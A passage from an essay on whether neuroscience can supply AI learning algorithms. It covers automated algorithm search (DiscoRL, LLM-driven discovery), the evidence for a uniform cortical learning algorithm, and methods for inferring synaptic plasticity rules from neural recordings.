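loss on the new task + Σᵢ kᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the value a weight had after the first task and kᵢ measures how much the first task depends on it. If kᵢ is 10, moving the weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss. If kᵢ is 0.1, the same move adds only 0.001, so training mostly changes the weights that the old task can spare. The images suggested the general strategy, but the way of calculating kᵢ came from statistics, and the method has not become a standard part of training large models.

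The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou described this pattern in *Inspired, but not mimicking*. He said that AI researchers mainly get "directional inspirations" from neuroscience about what to attempt, and usually need mathematics and engineering to do it. Brain research can also help them choose between existing methods. Hassabis and colleagues say that if neuroscientists find signs of an engineer's algorithm in the brain, engineers have a reason to put more effort into making it work. Gershman thinks this is a more plausible use of neuroscience than looking to it for new algorithms. Suggesting what to attempt and helping to choose between methods are both valuable, but neither gives researchers a complete algorithm to scale up.

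### Searching for learning algorithms by computer

Engineers can also have a program search for new learning algorithms, which requires neither brain data nor much human insight. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reports that a learning rule trained entirely on toy problems also worked, to some extent, on Atari games.

Five years later Google DeepMind published a much larger version, called DiscoRL, in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes the formula that turns experience into a target for the program to learn. In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, supplies the targets. It starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first.

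The search uses two loops. In the inner loop, many game-playing programs, or agents, learn by following the meta-network's targets. In the outer loop, DiscoRL works out how a small change to the meta-network would have altered the agents' later scores, and makes the changes that would have raised them. If θ stands for an agent's weights and φ for the meta-network's, a simplified version is:

θ′ = θ − α · ∇L(θ; φ)

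φ′ = φ + β · ∇J(θ′)

L is the error that the meta-network defines and the agent learns to reduce, and J is the reward the agent earns after it has learned. The first gradient is with respect to θ and the second with respect to φ, and α and β are the step sizes. Suppose φ were a single number that set how much agents changed after receiving less reward than they predicted. If agents with a slightly higher φ later earned more reward, the outer loop would raise it. In DiscoRL, φ is all the weights of a network, so the search can find rules that nobody would think to write down.

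The agents also make predictions whose meaning is set by the meta-network, not the designers. Some of these turned out to forecast large rewards or how uncertain the agent would soon be about what to do.

The first rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. DeepMind then froze it and used it to train new agents on two sets of games that had played no part in the search. Adding those games to the search produced Disco103, and the researchers tested both rules on more unfamiliar games, including *NetHack*, a dungeon game, and *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Oh and colleagues report that their rules beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks. They also report that the search produced better rules when they gave it more games and more experience, which extends the bitter lesson to the design of learning algorithms.

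*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the search took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. Gaspard, an independent researcher, also tested Disco103 in a much smaller setting, using simple agents that saw numbers instead of images and had far less practice. Disco103 beat DQN, DeepMind's hand-designed Atari method from the previous decade, on two of six games. On the Atari game *Breakout*, it scored 1.55 on average, compared with 9.18 for DQN. DiscoRL was not built for these conditions, but the results suggest that a discovered rule can be less general than its performance on large benchmarks implies.

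DiscoRL also discovered only part of a learning algorithm. It found a new objective, but people still chose the architecture, and the agents still adjusted their weights by following gradients. It has not produced a replacement for backpropagation or another new method of credit assignment, which many people hope to learn from the brain.

### Language models as algorithm designers

In 2026 several groups used language models to write the new algorithms. *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started with three standard reinforcement-learning programs and used a language model to propose changes to their code. The system tested each proposal in a short trial that used little compute, and ran full training only for the most promising. The final programs did better than the originals on all 26 combinations of algorithm and task, with median gains of 32% to 84% depending on the algorithm.

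The gains were smaller from stronger starting points. When the searches began with good open-source versions of one of the algorithms, the median improvement on nine tasks was 2.6%. Some of the largest gains were also unreliable. On a simulated pick-and-place task, the average score rose 141-fold, but the three individual runs scored about 3, 4 and 2,887. More encouragingly, separate searches kept finding similar improvements. Sixteen of 17 searches on one algorithm changed it to give less weight to extreme errors. Because the output is ordinary code, Li and colleagues could read what had changed, which is much harder with DiscoRL's meta-network.

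Other searches have gone further from existing designs. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that banned the standard mechanisms of reinforcement learning, so the language model had to find alternatives. After tuning, the resulting algorithms were competitive with established methods. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) presents an algorithm for games with several players, such as simplified poker. In 15 of 18 games, its strategies were harder for an ideal opponent to exploit than those of every rival algorithm tested.

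Such searches often fail. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that only 4 of 140 runs of FunSearch, an early system of this kind, reproduced its best-known mathematical result. But one success is enough if the answer is easy to check. An engineer can test a new algorithm by running it and measuring how well it learns, while a neuroscientist may need years of animal experiments to test a proposed learning rule for the cortex.

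People who doubt that language models are enough can therefore look for something better without studying brains. David Silver, who co-wrote the DiscoRL paper, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he wants to build a system that keeps learning from its own experience instead of from human writing. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's value at $5 billion and names Junhyuk Oh, the DiscoRL paper's first author, among the people joining it. Sutton has co-founded a company with a similar aim, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and that a modified form of backpropagation can stop networks from forgetting old skills. Neither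 company has yet shown that its approach works at scale.

Success by this route would not remove the danger that worries Byrnes. Asterisk reports that he expects AI researchers to converge on the same broad type of design as the brain's, with or without help from neuroscience. An algorithm found by search would still need a reward function, and researchers would not learn from the search how to write a safe one.

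### How far the past is a guide

Defenders of the brain route can reply that little has transferred because neuroscience is hard. Nobody has extracted the cortex's learning algorithm, so nobody has seen what AI would gain from it. Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that the algorithm would or would not be very valuable. If it is valuable, there might still have been a 90% chance that no one would have found it by now, given how crude the instruments have been. If it isn't, the chance of seeing no valuable transfer is 100%. The lack of transfer should then lower the estimate only from 50% to

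(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

The 90% is a guess, but the calculation shows why the record of borrowing is weak evidence about the period after a breakthrough. The record is better evidence that the breakthrough will take a long time, which gives other approaches more time to succeed first.

Convolutional networks can support the defenders. Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper reported which eye drove each of 45 cells, and recordings on that scale helped to inspire an architecture that dominated computer vision for years. Researchers can now observe thousands of neurons at once. Temporal-difference learning is harder for the defenders to account for, because engineers developed it before anyone found that the brain appears to use something like it. If engineers usually get there first, a successful extraction will mostly confirm what AI already has. Backpropagation supports the defenders,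 since no one has shown that brains use it, and brains may have a different solution to credit assignment that engineers have not found.

*A critique of pure learning* replies more boldly that what people want from AI is so close to human abilities that only a machine structured much like a brain could provide it. By analogy, an aeroplane flies faster and higher than a bird, but it can't dive into the water to catch a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. Language models have weakened this argument, because networks very unlike a brain now hold conversations and write software. The argument may still hold for abilities that these models lack.

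AI might also speed up neuroscience. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, another speaker, Gu, says that image-recognition programs already help researchers map neural connections quickly, and that comparing AI systems with the brain could suggest how intelligence forms. Better AI would then help researchers find the brain's algorithm sooner, even if AI had improved without neuroscience. But it would also speed up the automated search for algorithms, probably by more, because a program can test another program without preparing tissue or training a mouse. Brain research would start to catch up with automated search only if the search got stuck on a problem that the brain has solved, and if neuroscientists could recognise the solution in their data.

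## Does the cortex run one general learning algorithm?

Neuroscientists would find the brain's learning algorithm much easier to recognise if the whole cortex used the same one. Byrnes's forecast and Flourish's focus on columns both assume something close to a single algorithm. If the cortex instead contains hundreds of specialised procedures, a laboratory that worked out how the visual areas learn to see would have to start again for planning and language.

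"Cortical uniformity" covers at least three claims, which people often treat as one. The anatomy might be the same, with every area having the same kinds of cell in the same pattern of connections. The learning rule might be the same, so that a given pattern of activity changes a synapse in the same way in every area. Or every area might run the same algorithm with its own settings, such as how many cells of each kind it has or how fast its synapses change. Similar anatomy doesn't guarantee either of the other two. Two areas with identical wiring could have different enzymes at their synapses and so learn differently, and two areas with the same learning rule could be reducing different errors. The evidence is good for similar anatomy but thin for a shared learning rule. A shared algorithm with different settings is plausible but hard to test.

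### A circuit that repeats

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of one small unit, a narrow column of cells running down from the surface, repeated many millions of times. In his view, the columns all work in the same way, and the visual cortex sees while the motor cortex moves muscles because one receives signals from the eyes and the other sends signals towards the limbs. Douglas and Martin (2004) later suggested that activity in the upper layers of a patch of cortex settles on whichever interpretation of its input best fits the signals arriving from elsewhere. This proposal describes what the circuit computes from moment to moment, but not how it learns.

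Harris and Shepherd (2015), in *The neocortical circuit*, reviewed the wiring itself, mostly in the sensory and motor areas of rodents. A cubic millimetre of rodent cortex has about 100,000 neurons, which could form 10¹⁰ different connections, and it has about 10⁹ synapses. By one estimate more than half of those synapses belong to fibres from outside, and two connected neurons typically share four or five. That leaves roughly

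(0.5 × 10⁹) / 5 = 10⁸

connected pairs, or about one in a hundred of those possible. Such selective wiring could easily have differed from area to area, but Harris and Shepherd found that it mostly follows the same plan.

Harris and Shepherd sort the excitatory neurons, which are about 80% of cortical neurons, into three classes by where their fibres go. One class connects areas of cortex with each other and with the striatum, another sends signals down to the brainstem and spinal cord, and a third sends them back to the thalamus, through which most input reaches the cortex. In the areas for vision, touch and movement, signals tend to pass between the classes in a similar order. Three classes of inhibitory neuron also recur across areas. Harris and Shepherd compare cortical areas to hands and feet, which have similar bones in different proportions.

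The middle layer, where much of the input from the thalamus arrives, varies most. In rodents' touch cortex it forms a separate cluster of cells for each whisker, and in the star-nosed mole it contains a map of the nose. But some of this variation comes from the input, since rodents with extra whiskers develop a cluster for each extra whisker.

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) made the opposing case in *The atoms of neural computation*. (Adam Marblestone later wrote approvingly about Byrnes's theory.) An FAQ accompanying the article lists ways in which cortical areas differ. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, have up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses, as those in the primary visual areas. The most common type of inhibitory cell also differs between the visual and prefrontal cortex. Most excitatory synapses in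 the cortex weaken briefly when they fire repeatedly, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen.

These differences, which Harris and Shepherd accept, are mostly differences of amount, but they can have large effects. When a mouse runs, cells in its visual cortex respond more strongly to sights and cells in its auditory cortex respond less to sounds, although the two areas appear to have the same wiring. Harris and Shepherd point out that the same electronic circuit can amplify or weaken a signal, depending on the values of its components. A complete map of one column might therefore be a poor guide to what another column does, even if the two were wired identically.

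The standard circuit diagram is also biased because it came largely from the primary visual cortex, which has unusually dense and distinct layers. Across other areas, the cells gradually become sparser and the layers less distinct. The evidence for a repeated circuit is weakest in the frontal areas, which an engineer interested in planning would most want to understand.

### What a count of cell types can show

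Gene-expression atlases help here because they now cover the whole mouse brain. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026; not yet peer reviewed) draws on several of these atlases, which sort millions of cells into thousands of types.

Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one of them estimated that it might have as many as 1,000 types of cell. But the greatest variety, as Marblestone noted, is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but comparatively few types, and neighbouring parts of the cortex differ mainly in the proportions of each. Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law:

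T = c · Nᵏ

where N is the number of neurons in a region, T is the number of types and c is a constant. They report that k is below 1 for the regions that learn and above 1 for the regions that supply drives and reflexes. Suppose k were 0.2 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. A region with ten times as many neurons as its neighbour would then have about 1.6 times as many types in the first group, and about 16 times as many in the second.

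Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's two subsystems. A learning region grows by copying a module, while a steering region grows by adding new kinds of cell for new jobs. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in sequence and keeps the animal from inhaling its food. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing, so their paper is not independent support for his theory, but the atlas data are independent support.

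A short list of cell types limits how different the areas can be, because a synapse needs particular receptors and enzymes to follow a particular learning rule. If the prefrontal cortex used a radically different rule from the visual cortex, some of the difference should appear in which genes its cells use. The atlases show only modest differences between areas, so the cortex is unlikely to use hundreds of unrelated learning rules.

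Shared cell types don't show that the cortex runs only one algorithm. A processor and a memory chip are both made of a few kinds of transistor, but they differ in how these are wired. Growing nerve fibres can follow gradients of a few guidance molecules across the cortex, so the genome can wire two areas differently without needing a new cell type for either. Chen and Macosko allow for such differences, since they think evolution has adjusted the architecture and settings of learning in different parts of the cortex to suit different kinds of input.

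### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The best-known evidence that cortical areas share a way of learning comes from experiments that gave one area another area's input. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, operated on ferrets one day after birth. They removed the superior colliculus, where some fibres from the eyes normally end, and cut the auditory thalamus off from its usual input. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which relayed visual signals to the primary auditory cortex through its existing connections. Once the ferrets had grown up, the team compared them with normal adults.

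Many cells in a normal visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle. The team showed the ferrets moving stripes at different angles and calculated how selective each cell was. With four angles, the calculation amounts to

selectivity = √((r₀ − r₉₀)² + (r₄₅ − r₁₃₅)²) / (r₀ + r₄₅ + r₉₀ + r₁₃₅)

where r₀ is the cell's firing rate for stripes at 0 degrees, and so on. A cell that fires equally for every angle scores 0, and one that fires for a single angle scores 1. Rates of 10, 3, 1 and 3 spikes a second give a score of about 0.53. The 42 cells that the team recorded in the rewired auditory cortex were about as selective as 48 cells in normal visual cortex. They also fired at nearly the same average rate, 13.7 spikes a second compared with 14.2.

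The layout of the cells was less like that of visual cortex. In normal visual cortex, cells that prefer similar angles sit together, and the groups form pinwheels around points where all the angles meet. The rewired cortex had only about a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre. Its sideways connections had changed too. When the team injected a tracer at one spot, it travelled to about 12 separate patches of cells, as in visual cortex, compared with about 4 in normal auditory cortex. But the patches were larger and less regular than those in visual cortex.

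Sur's laboratory also tested whether the ferrets could see with this tissue. *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, a post on the blog Mind Hacks (2006), explains the method. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain, then trained each ferret to go one way when the normal side received a light and the other way when it heard a sound. When the researchers presented a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went the way they had learned for light, so they apparently perceived the signals as light even though the auditory cortex received them. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, but they couldn't make out stripes as fine as those a normal visual pathway can resolve.

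Their poorer eyesight may have come from worse input, because most of the signals came from a different class of retinal cell than those that supply the normal visual cortex. It therefore isn't strong evidence against a shared way of learning.

It is less clear what the good results show about the learning rule, because many different rules learn to detect edges from images. Cells that respond most strongly to edges at one angle appear in computer simulations with simple Hebbian rules and in the first layers of image-recognition networks trained with backpropagation. The ferrets' auditory cortex must have used one such rule, but not necessarily the one the visual cortex uses.

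Marcus and colleagues also object that the experiments involved only the primary sensory areas, which might share a pattern recogniser that the frontal cortex lacks. They add that chemical cues common to the visual and auditory pathways partly guided the fibres from the eyes. As of 2014, they knew of no successful attempt to route vision into an area as different as the prefrontal cortex. A learner with only the sensory areas' procedure might perceive very well but plan badly.

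The visual cortex shows similar flexibility in blind people. Brain scans published in 1996 showed activity there when blind people read Braille by touch. Later experiments showed that briefly disrupting the area with magnetic pulses caused reading errors, so it seems to contribute to the reading. This extends the ferret result to touch, and perhaps to language. However, both results involve sensory cortex taking on a new function, and don't show that the frontal cortex could learn to process visual input.

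Cortical areas with similar anatomy could also use different learning rules. Marcus and colleagues hypothesize that two large neurons in the same layer could look alike under a microscope but carry different molecular tags. One would strengthen or prune its synapses depending on whether it met a cell with a matching tag, while the other would follow a Hebbian rule. Researchers could test for different rules by applying the same pattern of activity to the same kind of synapse in visual and prefrontal cortex and measuring how much each synapse changed. Neither the ferret experiments nor the cell atlases included this comparison.

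### Ten computations or one algorithm with settings

Marcus and colleagues object mainly that the cortex has to do many different things. They list ten computations, including rapid recognition, working memory, choosing actions, routing signals, putting events in order and variable binding. Binding a variable means linking a placeholder to its current content, as when a listener takes "the dog" as the subject of one sentence and "the cat" as the subject of the next. They describe several quite different ways neurons might do this, and nobody knows which is right. They suggest that different areas specialise in different computations, though they call their list a preliminary guess. They also complain that supporters of Mountcastle's proposal still don't agree, decades later, on what the one repeated computation is.

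Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, tried to explain all ten with one algorithm. In his sketch, the cortex builds small models that predict one another's activity, and joins those that are compatible. For example, it joins a model of "purple" and a model of "jar" to make "purple jar". It understands "You jump" by combining a model that predicts a noun, a model that predicts a verb, and a third that predicts a noun followed by a verb. He explained working memory as the time a model takes to fade after use. To explain how the brain chooses actions, he relied partly on the basal ganglia, a group of structures outside the cortex that includes the striatum. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't looked closely at several items, and has since added a warning that the post contains mistakes. His sketch makes it conceivable that one algorithm could do all ten, but it isn't evidence that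 the brain has such an algorithm.

The list is a better argument against a single repeated circuit than against a single way of learning. Most of the ten are things a brain can do once it has learned, and only a couple, such as learning efficient codes for sensory input, are ways of learning. One training procedure can produce many kinds of computation. For example, language models learn to keep track of the subject of a sentence and to copy a name from earlier in a passage, although engineers programmed neither ability and trained every layer with the same rule.

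Some of the ten may also differ only in their settings. Wang (2020), in *Macroscopic gradients of synaptic excitation and inhibition in the neocortex*, argues that the differences between areas are not random, because excitation and inhibition change systematically from one end of the cortex to the other. A textbook model of neurons that excite one another shows how much such a gradient could do:

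τ · dr/dt = −r + w · r + I

Here r is the group's activity, I is its input from elsewhere, w is how strongly the neurons excite each other, and τ is how quickly a single neuron responds. If w is below 1, the activity fades with a time constant of τ / (1 − w) after the input stops. With τ at 20 milliseconds and w at 0.2, the time constant is 25 milliseconds, which would suit an area that has to follow a changing scene. With w at 0.95, it is 400 milliseconds. As w gets closer to 1, the activity can last as long as a person keeps a phone number in mind. Prefrontal neurons have many extra spines, which fits this idea because more spines usually mean more excitatory input. Vision and working memory might then need only different values of w in the same circuit.

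This defence can allow too much variation between areas. Suppose the cortex has 200 areas and the algorithm has 10 settings. If every area needs its own value for each setting, someone has to find 2,000 numbers, and the result would look much like the specialised modules that believers in uniformity reject. If each setting instead changes at a constant rate from the back of the cortex to the front, 20 numbers are enough, and an engineer could probably find them by trial and error. Believers in uniformity therefore need to say how many settings they will allow, because no discovery could count against their view if they add another setting whenever two areas turn out to differ.

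### What the cortex starts with

A foal stands within hours of birth and human newborns turn towards faces, though both have had almost no time to learn. People who think evolution "pretrained" the cortex can point to such behaviour, but in *Two subsystems* Byrnes attributes newborns' interest in faces to the brainstem. Behaviour alone can show that an ability is inborn, but not which part of the brain supplies it.

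More direct evidence comes from the visual cortex. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers covered an animal's eyes alternately, so that it never used both together. The cortex still developed matching maps of preferred angles for the two eyes. Since the eyes had no shared experience to learn from, some researchers concluded that the map depends on an inborn scaffold of connections. The ferret results suggest that the scaffold is helpful but not essential, because the ferrets' auditory cortex presumably had no scaffold for visual angles and still developed equally selective cells, though in a less orderly map.

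The cortex could have both an inborn scaffold and a single learning rule, so an engineer would need to know how elaborate the scaffold is. Byrnes accepted in 2020 that the genome probably specifies roughly which areas connect to which. He wasn't sure whether this meant tens of connections among a few regions or millions among thousands of tiny ones, though he guessed that it contributed little to human intelligence. If he is right, a program could start with a crude scaffold and learn the rest. If evolution took a long time to get the scaffold right, and language or planning depends on it, a program with only the learning rule would be less capable than hoped.

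### Learners outside the cortex

Even if the cortex is completely uniform, other parts of the brain also learn. Chen and Macosko class the striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus as learning regions, but describe them as distinct from the cortex in evolution and function, with their own repeating units. In standard accounts, the cerebellum learns from errors in movement, the striatum learns from rewards, and the hippocampus can store an event after a single exposure. Marcus and colleagues think the cortex also needs the thalamus and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, to carry out thoughts that take several steps, because something has to control which area sends information to which.

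Someone who extracted only the cortex's procedure might therefore have a program that builds an excellent model of the world but doesn't learn which plans work. Engineers could try to fill that gap with existing methods. Researchers could still manage to discover four or five learning procedures, but not several hundred. Flourish could succeed without finding one algorithm for the whole brain, but only if columns from one part of the cortex are a reliable guide to the rest. The most useful evidence on this would come from comparing how synapses in the frontal and visual cortex change while an animal learns.

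## Can a learning rule be inferred from recordings?

Researchers have to find out how synapses change in one part of the cortex before they can compare two parts. They can't watch all of a circuit's synapses change, so they try to infer the learning rule from what they can record, mainly the activity of neurons and the animal's behaviour. This often works in simulations, where they already know the rule. In living animals they have recovered only parts of rules, and the closest to a complete formula comes from fruit flies choosing between two smells.

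### The unknown function

Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, put the problem in one line:

Δw = g(x, y, w, r)

Here x and y are again the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, w is the connection's present strength, and r is a broadcast signal such as reward. The unknown function g is the learning rule. In Hebb's rule, g is proportional to xy. In the rule Erkki Oja published in 1982, g is xy − y²w. The extra term weakens strong connections onto active neurons, which prevents the runaway growth that Hebb's rule can cause.

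To search for g, Mehta and colleagues write it as a sum of simple terms with unknown coefficients:

Δw = θ₁xy + θ₂xr + θ₃w + θ₄y²w + …

If θ₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, the sum is Hebb's rule. If θ₁ is 1, θ₄ is −1 and the rest are 0, it is Oja's rule. In the fullest version, each of the four quantities can be raised to the power 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3⁴ = 81 terms. A small neural network can replace the sum, which makes the rule more flexible but much harder to interpret.

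If researchers could see w changing, finding the coefficients would be a routine exercise in curve-fitting. Since they can't, they simulate the circuit. They give the simulation the stimuli that the animal received, let its connections change according to a guessed g, and measure how far its activity departs from the recording:

error = (1/T) Σₜ (mₜ − oₜ)²

where mₜ is the simulated activity at time t, oₜ is the observed activity and T is the number of time steps. They then adjust the coefficients to reduce the error, and repeat the whole process many times. A decade earlier, Linderman, Stock and Adams (2014), in *A framework for studying synaptic plasticity with neural spike train data*, had also treated the strengths as hidden quantities, and used statistical sampling to estimate from the neurons' spikes how they had changed.

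Inferring a learning rule takes good data because different rules can produce nearly the same responses at first. Suppose a neuron's response to a fixed stimulus equals the strength of one connection, which starts at 0.5. A Hebbian rule that adds a tenth of the response to that strength each time produces 0.5, 0.55 and 0.605 as the first three responses. A rule that always adds 0.05, whatever the receiving neuron does, produces 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. Ordinary measurement noise would hide the difference. After ten changes, the responses are about 1.30 and 1.00, so a longer recording could distinguish the two rules.

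### When more data doesn't help

Some rules make identical predictions however long the recording lasts. Compare a plain Hebbian rule with one that works only when the animal receives a reward:

Hebbian: Δw = 0.1 · x · y

Reward-gated: Δw = 0.1 · r · x · y

If the sending neuron is active on every trial (x = 1), and y and r are each 1 or 0, there are four kinds of trial.

| Receiving neuron | Reward | Change under the Hebbian rule | Change under the reward-gated rule |
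|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Active | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| Silent | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Silent | No | 0 | 0 |

If the animal gets a reward every time, only the rows with a reward apply, and both rules predict the same changes. After ten trials with the neuron active, each predicts that the connection has grown by 1.0. If the experimenter instead withholds the reward on half of the ten trials, the Hebbian rule still predicts 1.0 but the gated rule predicts 0.5.

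To tell the rules apart, the recordings must include trials in which the receiving neuron is active but no reward follows. A varying reward doesn't guarantee such trials. Suppose the neuron makes the animal press a lever that always delivers juice. The reward then varies, but it comes exactly when the neuron is active, so even a year of recordings wouldn't show which rule the animal uses.

Natural variation in reward can also mislead researchers. If the animal sometimes misses its reward because it is drowsy, and drowsiness itself slows learning, the recordings will favour the gated rule even if reward has no effect on the synapse. Withholding the juice at random avoids both problems. Researchers can also switch a neuron on or off with light, or change which neurons' activity triggers the reward.

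Mehta and colleagues give an even simpler case of rules that data can't separate. If a neuron's activity x is only ever 0 or 1, x and x² are always equal, so no analysis can tell which of them a rule contains. In their simulations they set the activity for a smell to 0.75 to avoid this. They expect that unlimited data would single out one rule. But real data come only from the situations an animal encounters, and an AI using the rule might encounter very different ones.

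### Credit assignment

People looking for the brain's algorithm want a formula that fits the data, and they hope it will also explain how a synapse changes in a way that improves behaviour even though it is many steps away from any muscle.

Suppose two neurons with activities a and b control an output of 2a − b, and the output is too low by 1. Backpropagation multiplies the error by each neuron's outgoing weight, so the first neuron receives a signal of +2 and the second a signal of −1. If each neuron's activity changes by a tenth of its signal, a rises by 0.2, b falls by 0.1, and the output rises by 0.5. If both neurons instead received a signal of +1, each activity would rise by 0.1 and the output by only 0.1. With outgoing weights of 1 and −2, that shared signal would lower the output by 0.1 and increase the error.

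In a deeper network, the calculation passes backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron's signal, δ, is the sum of the signals in the next layer, weighted by its connections to that layer and scaled by how responsive the neuron is at the time. The change in an incoming connection is then

Δw = η · x · δ

This looks a lot like Hebb's rule, with the receiving neuron's activity replaced by a teaching signal made for that neuron. A synapse can easily do the multiplication, but supplying δ is hard because a real neuron probably gets no information about how strong its outgoing connections are several cells away. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Standard backpropagation also sends activity forwards and errors backwards at separate times, and many neuroscientists have doubted that brains do that.

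One proposed substitute, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random connections. In the two-neuron example, suppose these have strengths of 1 and 0.5. Then a rises by 0.1 and b rises by 0.05. The change in b is in the wrong direction, but the output still rises by 0.15. Learning works as long as the random connections agree with the true ones on the whole, and in many versions the forward connections gradually come to match the feedback connections. A later method, information alignment, also adjusts the feedback connections and trains large networks better.

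Another family of rules needs no feedback connections. In node perturbation, each neuron's activity fluctuates at random, and a synapse changes according to whether the reward went up or down at the same time. The output improves when the activity of neuron a happens to rise and gets worse when that of neuron b does, so on average both neurons learn the right direction. But all the neurons fluctuate at once, so in a network of thousands, the effect of any one of them is almost lost among the others, which makes learning very slow.

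Several recent theories place the solution in the shape of the neuron. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, receive much of their sensory input near the cell body and much of their feedback from other areas on distant branches called apical dendrites, so activity and teaching signals could arrive together without getting mixed up. The preprint *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) develops one such theory, in which feedback to the dendrites triggers bursts of spikes that change the synapses. In simulations, networks using this rule learned complex image recognition and tasks with rewards. The theory also predicts that inhibitory cells limit how many different error signals can reach the neurons, which experimenters could test.

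### Recognising a rule in an artificial network

In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues used artificial neural networks to study what neuroscientists would need to measure to identify a learning rule. They trained 1,056 networks on images or speech, each with one of four rules: feedback alignment, information alignment and two common versions of backpropagation. They took 21 snapshots of each network during training and calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of the weights or of the neurons' activity. They then trained a separate program to identify the rule from these statistics.

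With complete and noiseless measurements, the best program almost always identified the right rule, while guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Most of its mistakes were between the two versions of backpropagation, which differ more in the size of their weight changes than in the direction. It did almost as well on network designs it had not been trained on. It did worst when Nayebi and colleagues trained it on networks that learned from labelled examples and tested it on networks that learned without labels, or trained it on deep networks and tested it on shallow ones. Its poorer performance on unfamiliar objectives is a serious weakness for brain research, because nobody knows what objective the cortex is learning to meet.

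The results under noise were more encouraging. Using a single network design, Nayebi and colleagues added random errors, hid most of the units, and tested whether the program could distinguish feedback alignment from information alignment. As the noise increased, weight statistics quickly became useless, while activity statistics remained much more informative, even with only a few hundred units. Snapshots spread across training were also far more useful than the same number taken close together. A laboratory might therefore do better to record several hundred neurons at intervals throughout learning than to take noisy images of synapses.

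Neuroscientists can't get the same information by recording an adult animal that has finished learning. Nayebi and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which researchers couldn't distinguish many kinds of learning rule using the average responses of adult monkeys' visual neurons to pictures. In a 2015 study, Lim and colleagues did infer a rule from recordings of monkeys viewing new and familiar pictures, but they assumed the rule was Hebbian and estimated only its settings.

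The program of Nayebi and colleagues has a related limitation. They trained it on networks that used four known learning rules, so it would assign one of those four even to recordings from a brain that uses a fifth. They also left out pure Hebbian learning and node perturbation because these train deep networks badly or not at all. That was reasonable for a study of networks that work, but a brain might use such a rule in some of its circuits.

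### Changing the brain's link to the world

Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, proposed an experiment that doesn't need a library of labelled brains. In a brain-machine interface, electrodes or a microscope record an animal's neurons, and a computer turns their activity into movement, such as that of a cursor on a screen. The experimenter writes the formula that connects the neurons to the cursor and therefore knows exactly how each neuron affects the result, which nobody knows for ordinary behaviour.

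Suppose a monkey has learned to control a cursor whose position is 2a − b. The experimenter can also change the formula overnight, to 2a + b. If the monkey's brain assigns credit using an internal map of what each neuron does, the map is now out of date, and when the cursor is too low, the brain will raise a and lower b. This still helps, because the gain from a is greater than the loss from b. If the brain learns by trial and error instead, it will find that raising either neuron's activity helps and will raise both. The experimenter can tell the two kinds of learning apart by checking whether b rises or falls.

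Portes and colleagues tested a more elaborate version on simulated networks with many neurons. They recorded how activity changed over time within trials, both before and after learning, and checked which rule better predicted the direction of the change that learning produced. The method usually identified the right rule, even when they had to estimate the network's internal map from its activity before the switch.

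The method failed in several situations that might be common in real brains. If the internal map improved during training, the difference between the rules faded, so the experimenter would have to look early in training. Strong visual feedback could make trial-and-error learning look like learning that uses an internal map. When the neurons fluctuated mostly in step, the method couldn't reliably identify a network using a map. A real monkey might also learn in its cerebellum, basal ganglia and cortex at the same time, or pay more attention, and the simulation included neither.

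Portes and colleagues didn't apply the method to animals, and they warned that it might need recordings from many neurons over a long time. Researchers already have much of the equipment for such recordings. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, mice used a single neuron in the motor cortex to bring a reward within reach of their tongues. The experimenters chose a new controlling neuron for each session and recorded a median of 481 neurons in the same patch of cortex.

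### Fitting the formula, and flies

Nayebi and Portes ask which of a few rules a network is using, while Mehta and colleagues try to recover the formula itself. They first simulated 1,000 neurons that learned by Oja's rule, and gave their method the neurons' activity but not the strengths of the connections. The coefficients for the two terms in Oja's rule, xy and y²w, approached their true values of 1 and −1, and all the others approached 0. The method remained accurate when it received the activity of only half the neurons. When many neurons were missing and the recordings were also noisy, it spread the effect over a number of wrong terms. The method was also given a simulated circuit with the same wiring as the one it was studying, which researchers seldom have for a mammal.

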